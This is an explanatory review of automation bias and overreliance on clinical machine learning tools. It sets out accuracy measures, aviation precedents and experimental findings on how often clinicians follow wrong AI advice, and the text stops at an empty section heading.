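# Overreliance on automation in clinical machine learning, and the case for human involvement and follow-up studies

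## What is overreliance on automation, and what is recommended against it?

Overreliance on automation means following an automated system's output when it is wrong, or failing to check it when a check was called for. Researchers first described the problem in aviation. It became a medical concern when hospitals began to install software that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Much of that software now falls under clinical machine learning, which covers programs that have learned patterns from patient data and that clinicians use to predict, detect, classify or recommend.

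The tools differ in what they show clinicians. A sepsis risk score estimates from a patient's record how likely the patient is to have or develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes one such tool, Sepsis Watch, whose designers reduced a continuous risk number to three brightly coloured levels. Specialist nurses monitor these levels and pass their own assessment to emergency physicians. A polyp detector works on the live video of a colonoscopy and draws a box around tissue that resembles a polyp. A mammogram reader suggests a category on BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade how suspicious a breast image looks. A large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained model behind ChatGPT, takes a description of a case in ordinary words and answers with a diagnosis in prose. "Model output" here covers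 all of these. Some outputs are easier to check than others. An endoscopist can immediately examine the tissue inside the box, but a nurse who sees a high sepsis score may have nothing comparable to look at, because the patient may not yet show clear signs of the illness.

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on LLMs in infectious disease, anticipates a case in which a model advises antiretroviral drugs too early for a patient with both HIV and a cryptococcal infection, and the physician prescribes them. In an error of omission,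 the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it, as when an endoscopist overlooks a polyp that has no box around it.

Even careful clinicians can make either error. Guidance from the University of York, *Considering human-machine interaction*, illustrates this with an insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically in intensive care. The pump has managed septic patients well before, so staff reasonably rely on it. Then a patient needs tighter blood sugar control than usual, and the pump does not adjust for it. A clinician notices because of training on the pump's likely failings and a readable explanation of its decisions. Without the training and explanation, relying on the pump would have harmed the patient.

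The opposite failure is to ignore correct advice. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) refers to "errors of dismissal" and notes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms, sometimes because the content does not suit the patient and sometimes because the alarm interrupts their work. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires two rates: how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them, because a clinician who accepts every output of a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without exercising any judgement.

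### Measures of a model's accuracy

Most models produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software raises an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

A nurse or physician facing an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. This value depends on how common the condition is.

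Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a sepsis score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The score flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so 40 of its 135 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 30%. On a ward where only 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same score produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 7%.

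Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 20% risk of an event, about 20 in 100 of them will have it. A model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would still rank patients in the right order, but it would mislead anyone who took its percentages at face value. Developers often report the "area under the curve", which summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds, instead of calibration or positive predictive value. In *Do no harm*, a set of guidelines for machine learning in health care, Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) object that many of those thresholds would be useless on a ward. They often prefer sensitivity and positive predictive value at a threshold that a hospital could work with.

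### From the cockpit to the clinic

Researchers studying automation had linked rare conditions to ignored alarms well before machine learning reached hospitals. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, and disuse meant neglect of automation. They said false alarms commonly caused disuse, often because designers had set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event was. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a task without regard for its effect on the people left to supervise it. Parasuraman and Riley thought abuse could encourage both misuse and disuse.

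Around the same time, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators measured misuse directly in an experiment that she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students "flew" a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and for six others it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

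Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (about 65%), and only one student followed none. Too much trust in the aid does not explain this very well, since the students guessed on average that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right.

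Pilots did no better in a related test than the undergraduates earning course credit. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had been reminded before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards they agreed that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

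Medicine was slower to study the question. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) searched several research fields for studies of the effect, with a focus on health care, and kept 74 of 13,821 papers. In her thesis version of the review, Goddard pooled the four most comparable clinical experiments. Clinicians who received wrong computer advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it, a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Many clinicians would have been wrong on these cases without the advice, so the 54% greatly overstates its effect.

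Goddard considered the clearest measure to be how often clinicians dropped a correct answer after consulting the software. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that recorded it. In her own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, with advice that was correct 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but in 5.2% of cases they changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one. As in the flight simulator, the aid helped overall but also caused some errors.

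Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, extended the warning to machine learning models. They feared that overreliance would eventually lead to deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability. Their evidence was indirect. They cited a study in which 30 medical residents read electrocardiograms less accurately when the tracings carried wrong computer diagnoses (48% versus 57%), and another in which computer marks on difficult mammograms reduced the better readers' sensitivity. Both studies concern overreliance at the moment of decision, so they don't show what clinicians can do once the aid is removed.

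In their other example, researchers had trained several models on 14,199 patients with pneumonia to predict who might die, as a guide to who could be treated at home. One model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the rest. This matched the data, in which 5.4% of the patients with asthma had died, compared with 11.3% of those without. But the hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment had protected them. A physician who followed the model and sent such a patient home would have withheld that protection. The researchers found the problem because they could read this model's rules. They could not inspect the other models they tested in the same way.

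McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017), in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, replied within two months that such concerns might be fair but were not specific to machine learning. They were surely right about reliance. The residents in the electrocardiogram study deferred to software that followed fixed rules, as AHRQ PSNet's *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* points out. The asthma case is harder to dismiss as a general problem. Confounding of this sort can mislead any statistical analysis, but when a model finds its own patterns among thousands of variables, nobody has an obvious occasion to notice it.

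### The recommendation

The usual advice is that clinicians should stay involved from a tool's design through its daily use, that computer scientists, clinicians and epidemiologists should build and monitor it together, and that someone should keep studying it after deployment. The early statements of this advice are opinion pieces and guidance documents based on cases like the asthma example, not on trials of the advice itself.

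The argument for human involvement is that clinicians know things the record does not contain. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2019 paper, recommends including health professionals in the development team from the start, partly so that they can recognise spurious associations before they affect patients. Wiens and colleagues describe a model for predicting infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* that had linked certain drugs with high risk. Clinicians who read the list of these drugs noticed that it included oral vancomycin, which is a treatment for the infection. The model had in effect learned that doctors already suspected the disease. The developers fixed this by training only on data from at least two days before the diagnosis.

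Catching errors at the bedside is a different job from reading a list of variables in a meeting, and Skitka's students and the pilots did badly at it. A doctor's signature on the decision may therefore add little protection. According to recent work on oversight cited in *From model failure to system harm* (September 2026), a clinician's presence protects patients only if that clinician has the knowledge to judge the output, enough free attention to do so, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in. Some clinicians interviewed about a sepsis alert already in use for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) worried about relying on the alert too much.

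Mixed teams can help address the oddities of medical data. Hospitals enter diagnosis codes after a visit, mainly for billing, and Wiens and colleagues warn that the codes may correspond poorly to what the patient actually had. A computer scientist who takes the codes as the truth will train a model to predict billing rather than illness. Wiens and colleagues also cite work on hospital infections in which variables that signalled risk at one hospital were protective at another. Their list of people to involve includes machine learning researchers, nurses, administrators, regulators, patients and families, but does not name epidemiologists. *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2021) names epidemiologists and statisticians as the people who understand the limits and biases of such records. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning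 for healthcare that matters*, add that clinicians should join early enough to question whether a problem needs machine learning at all.

The case for follow-up studies is that clinical conditions change and that an accurate model may not improve care. Wiens and colleagues recommend first running a model in "silent" mode, where experts review its live predictions but nobody acts on them, then testing its effect on care, and then continuing to monitor it because patient populations and clinical protocols change. Cabitza and colleagues wanted proof of clinically important improvement over usual care before regulators approved a tool. AHRQ PSNet quotes a similar principle from the grading of medical evidence, that a test that does not improve the outcomes patients care about has no use, however accurate it is.

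The World Health Organization (WHO) gave the advice official standing in June 2021, when it issued its first global report on AI in health, with six principles to limit the risks (UN News, 2021, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*). The first principle is to protect human autonomy, by which WHO means that people stay in control of medical decisions. The last is to promote AI that is "responsive and sustainable", which includes assessing a tool during actual use (list reprinted by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, 2022). These are ethical principles, separate from the legal duties of makers and hospitals.

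### Two separate questions

The advice addresses whether clinicians catch the model's errors and whether the model stays accurate. Researchers can study the first question in an afternoon by showing clinicians outputs that the researchers know are wrong. The second depends on how well the model fits its patients, so studying it requires comparing outputs with what later happened to those patients, over months or years and in each place that uses the tool. A good answer to one question tells a hospital little about the other, because vigilant clinicians may be using a model that has become less accurate, and even a model that has stayed accurate makes some errors that nobody catches.

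The two failures can also compound each other. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a usually reliable system that is given a case unlike its training data and produces a confident but mistaken estimate of low cancer risk. A busy clinician does not question the estimate and stops considering alternatives. According to the same paper, people are least likely to catch an automated error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

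## How often do clinicians follow a wrong model output?

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases whose correct answer they know. They take images or records from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, or write short fictitious cases called vignettes, and ask clinicians to judge each case with a model output beside it. In some cases the output is wrong, because the researchers either planted an error or ran a real model and kept its mistakes. The clinicians usually do not know which outputs are wrong.

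How often clinicians appear to follow a wrong model output depends heavily on the comparison researchers use. Some compare clinicians' answers after wrong advice from the model with their answers after right advice, and others compare them with answers given without advice. A third method is to ask each clinician to answer alone, then show them the model's advice and count how often they change a correct answer to an incorrect one. Comparing wrong advice with right advice tends to produce the largest numbers, because the difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice.

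### Mammograms and chest X-rays

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

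Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, though even the most experienced graded fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The gap of about 60 points among the inexperienced is harder to interpret because nobody read the mammograms unaided, so we don't know how many of the 12 these radiologists would have graded correctly on their own. The system was also a simulation, which is one reason *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

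In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, the three inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

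Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a much larger group in a study that JAMA published in December 2023. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and randomised 457 of them, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to Miliard in *JAMA research*, they judged two vignettes unaided, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model's prediction.

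AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations, while the biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The 2.2-point gain from adding explanations to the biased model was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because the biased model's explanations revealed its bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

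A later experiment on the same illness tested treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% among the 125 who saw inaccurate predictions, and was 55% among another 134 who used a version that withheld those predictions. The 12-point loss from wrong advice is close to the 11-point loss in Jabbour's study.

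### A randomised trial with AI-trained physicians

These participants had not been specifically trained to work with AI. Two thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour's study did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues therefore recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

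In one trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half were offered unmodified recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes. The trial's MedPath entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

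Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, with the most weight on the leading diagnosis. Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

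These averages probably understate the effect of the errors. They appear to cover all six vignettes, and on three of them both groups had unmodified advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about twice the overall gap, or 23 points before adjustment. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, so the gap was probably even wider among those who did.

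The effect was still large after 20 hours of instruction, even though participants could choose whether to use the tool. The training may still have helped. Every participant had received it, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

### The missing control group

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A wrong diagnosis in a textbook or from a respected colleague may also mislead a physician. If so, the trial measured ordinary suggestibility, and "automation bias" is too specific a term for it.

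The trial cannot show whether physicians would have followed the same wrong advice from a human colleague. Its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT. Settling the question would require a group that read the same vignettes and the same flawed advice, word for word, but believed that a human colleague had written it. If this group lost as many points as the group given flawed ChatGPT advice, the loss would not be specific to automation. If it lost fewer, the difference would be the part due to automation. An unaided group would also be useful, since without one we do not know whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

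*Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on chest X-rays, used nearly the same control. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it inaccurate, and part of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Physicians diagnosed significantly less accurately when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses less accurate.

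This supports the objection but does not settle it for LLMs, because the experiment varied only the label. An LLM also differs from a colleague in other ways, such as the length, fluency and speed of its answers. The label may also matter in some conditions. A follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

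Physicians may be vulnerable to wrong advice from any source, in which case teaching them about the particular weaknesses of AI may do little good. Even so, a flawed model can affect more patients than a mistaken colleague, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that has installed it.

### Two rates of reliance

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the first experiment described here to record both what clinicians thought before seeing the advice and how they responded to it when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, has an LLM answer from them, and shows the passages as citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of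 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own. CORA's wrong answers were real mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

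To examine this average more closely, Chanda and colleagues calculated the two rates needed to measure appropriate reliance, using only cases where following the model could change the outcome.

Correct advice adopted = wrong first answers changed to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the physician was first wrong and the model right

Wrong advice resisted = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the physician was first right and the model wrong

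The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Ideally both rates would be 100%. The remaining decisions follow by subtraction from the published totals:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
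| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 23 harmful reversals therefore followed wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that matched CORA's, so these are not cases of overreliance. When the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician reached the correct answer after reconsidering.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how often physicians follow wrong outputs. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have beaten the physicians' actual accuracy of 82.6% while following every one of CORA's errors.

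The average moves so little because wrong advice was rare. Physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% on the 644 decisions where CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% on the 92 where it was wrong. If both effects had stayed the same size, CORA could have been wrong in nearly half of all decisions before average accuracy fell below the unaided level. Physicians would probably notice such a poor tool and stop following it, but an error rate of 20% or 30% could easily go unnoticed in a study that reported only an overall gain.

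### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that physicians can check an LLM's answer. In the dermatology study, on questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Physicians therefore had good reason to give more weight to an answer that citations appeared to support.

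Physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases (34.8%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they saw no supporting citation. When CORA was right, perceived support raised the adoption of correct advice from 34.0% to 76.9%. Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage covered the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

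These figures are imprecise because they are based on 48 decisions. The study also did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their first choice may have been more inclined both to see support in the passage and to switch. That doubt could explain part of the pattern. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations made physicians more likely overall to follow its wrong answers.

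Some of the improvement from 70.8% to 82.6% may not have come from the model. Every physician answered twice, and people sometimes correct themselves just by thinking again. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, or with the guidelines alone.

### Estimates of tumour cells

In a multiple-choice format, a physician can only keep an answer or switch to another. Model outputs are often numbers, and a clinician can move part of the way towards a number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this in pathology, where laboratories need an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample before they run genetic tests on it. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with the prediction of a working AI model in view. The model was very accurate on about half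 the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The experts' estimates improved overall. To count harmful changes, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one form of DNA sequencing, and treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert followed a wrong prediction and changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one. This rate is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found in older studies.

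Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists vary a great deal on this task, and an expert who judges the same image twice may land on different sides of the threshold by chance. Since nobody repeated the task without AI, the results don't show how many of the changes were due to the model.

For partial movement, psychologists use a measure called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

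If an expert first estimates 20%, the model predicts 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight given to the model's prediction is 0.5. People given advice in experiments usually move about 0.3 of the way towards it, according to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, and general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI moved about 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical model, the AI's prediction counted nearly as much as the expert's first estimate. Averaging two independent estimates is often a good strategy, so a weight near 0.5 is not in itself a sign of poor judgement, but it becomes one if experts give the same weight to predictions they could have recognised as wrong.

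### Experience of the outcome

The physicians in the experiments above never learned whether the model had been right. They might grow warier if they saw the results of their decisions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly" sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they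 rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients with the favourable label and 47.2 for the others, although the correct rating was zero for both groups.

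In the first experiment, the average ratings differed by 18.5 points in the direction of the label, and the small sample of 60 patients is unlikely to explain this difference. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and chance alone can easily make the recovery rates of such small groups differ by 20 points. But chance would mislead some physicians in one direction and some in the other, so its effect would roughly cancel out in the average of 105 ratings.

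Vinas and colleagues offer a better defence of the physicians. The disease was unfamiliar, the physicians had no other information about the patients, and nothing suggested that the classification was untested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring to this one at the start was defensible. The ratings at the end are harder to defend, because by then the physicians had seen the recoveries. Real patients come with histories and test results, and real outcomes may take months to appear, so we cannot tell from the experiments how quickly a hospital's staff would notice a bad model.

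### Why the reported rates differ so much

Clinicians seem to follow wrong advice 7%, 35% or 80% of the time, depending on the study. Much of this spread comes from different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues got 7% by dividing the harmful changes by all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right. Chanda and colleagues got 35% by dividing 17 harmful changes by the 48 cases where a physician who was initially correct received a wrong answer from the model. Dividing by all 736 decisions would have given 2.3%. The 80% is the share of wrongly labelled mammograms that inexperienced radiologists graded incorrectly, some of which they might have got wrong anyway.

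A fairer method is to compare accuracy with and without advice, using only the cases where the advice was wrong. This is possible for four of the sources above and for the older clinical experiments that Goddard pooled.

| Source | Task | Correct without advice | Correct with wrong advice | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard's four pooled experiments | Various clinical decisions | 58% | 46% | 12 |
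| Jabbour's study, in AuntMinnieEurope | Causes of respiratory failure | 73% | 62% | 11 |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Treatment of respiratory failure | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | False marks on brain scans | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 52% | 34% | 18 |

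The losses range from 11 to 18 points across decades of technology and quite different tasks, so they are more alike than the headline figures suggest. The comparison is rough, because the aneurysm row combines readers who lost 40 points with readers who lost none, and the dermatology row is based on 92 decisions. Still, between one and two decisions in ten is a better single estimate of the loss from wrong advice than the 60-point gap from the mammograms.

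The remaining differences depend partly on the clinician's experience. Inexperienced readers lost far more accuracy than experienced ones in both imaging studies that separated them. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. This is the clearest contrary result, but it is hard to reconcile with Qazi's trial, in which qualified physicians did lose accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, since a physician who knows a condition well can check the advice against that knowledge.

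The measured rate of overreliance also depends on what a study counts as an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, scored the BI-RADS categories that residents assigned separately from what they recommended doing next. Wrong AI estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the categories, so scoring only those would have shown little overreliance. But in 19.4% of the cases where residents had the category right, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate.

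The measurements do not give a single rate of overreliance, so any figure needs to be reported with its denominator and comparison group. Why some clinicians defer more than others, and what reduces deference, are separate questions.

### What planted errors leave out

An experiment with planted errors estimates the effect of a wrong output once it has appeared. Estimating harm in a hospital also requires knowing how often the model is wrong there. If wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, a model that errs on 5% of patients will cause about 6 additional wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, and might well do more good than harm. A model that errs on 30% will cause about 36.

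The calculation assumes that clinicians respond to an error the same way however common errors are, which is doubtful. Qazi and colleagues altered half the vignettes in one group, and Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in the main set. Participants who notice several errors within an hour may become suspicious. On a ward, months may pass between errors, and people watch a reliable system less closely, so the experiments may understate the problem. Researchers also often build test sets with extra cancers, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a reading list with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing.

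Other features of the experiments would tend to make clinicians follow a wrong output more often than they do in practice. A physician reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, repeat a blood test or wait until morning, which are ordinary ways to discover that a diagnosis is wrong. Chanda and colleagues told their participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks. A wrong answer harmed nobody, and a volunteer with 16 questions to finish in under half an hour has less reason to check than a doctor who will see the patient again. On the other hand, most volunteers were not distracted by phone calls or other waiting patients. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger, and the experiments were not designed to measure this.

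Researchers plant errors that are definitely wrong and that a competent clinician could catch, but the errors of real models are not always so clear or detectable. Jabbour's biased model was wrong in a systematic way that its explanations exposed. A real model may be slightly miscalibrated for one group of patients, which no single case would reveal. Studies that use the naturally occurring errors of a working model, as those in dermatology and pathology did, avoid this problem but collect few wrong outputs for the effort.

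These studies almost never examine errors of omission. Nearly all of them show clinicians a case with a model output and measure whether they follow it. Skitka's students missed events that their aid failed to announce, but the clinical vignettes do not reproduce that situation because each one already asks for the participant's full attention.

Even if clinicians rarely over-rely on a tool, it may not be worth having. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a nurse may appropriately rely on a correct sepsis score after the team has already started antibiotics, so the score may not change the patient's care. Researchers have to compare assisted with unassisted care in working clinics to learn whether patients fare better.

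## Why do trained clinicians defer, and what reduces it?

Clinicians follow wrong advice partly because following advice usually works. Suppose a physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a model does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 83% of the time.

Chance that the model is right = (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.80)] = 83%

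A physician who deferred to the model in every disagreement would become much more accurate but would also adopt all the model's errors. If the model were right only 70% of the time, by the same calculation it would be right in 37% of disagreements, and the physician should usually keep their own answer. To choose well, the physician has to know roughly how accurate both are on this kind of case, and few physicians have that information.

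A reliable tool also makes checking look like a poor use of time. If a check takes two minutes and the model errs once in 100 cases, a clinician who checks everything spends 200 minutes for each error found. If the model errs once in four cases, the clinician spends eight. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* cites earlier research that linked automation bias to consistently high model accuracy. In their mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. Every radiologist saw these correct suggestions first, so we don't know how much they added to the deference that followed.

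### Attention and the cost of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey explained overreliance mainly through attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they reviewed experiments on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. It arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as when a nurse has to give drugs while monitoring a risk score. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias and that it can affect teams as well as individuals, so having a second clinician check the work may not prevent it.

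Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because many of the physicians in the vignette experiments had one case in front of them and nothing else to do. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, to see whether the bias requires multitasking. The bias also appeared in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the output was hard to verify. A pharmacist can check a dose against a table in seconds, but checking a diagnosis of heart failure means weighing the history, examination and X-ray again, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save. Lyell and Coiera therefore suggested reducing the mental load on users. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias differed significantly from a control condition, so the link with difficulty of verification is only suggestive.

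*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* fits neither account neatly. Participants in this experiment missed prescribing errors that the software had failed to flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more complex tasks and interruptions did not affect either kind of error. The interruptions may have been too mild to matter, and a complex prescription is not necessarily harder to verify than a simple one. The researchers still considered verification central to the problem, but they reported that the remedies tested so far had achieved little.

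### Anchoring and time pressure

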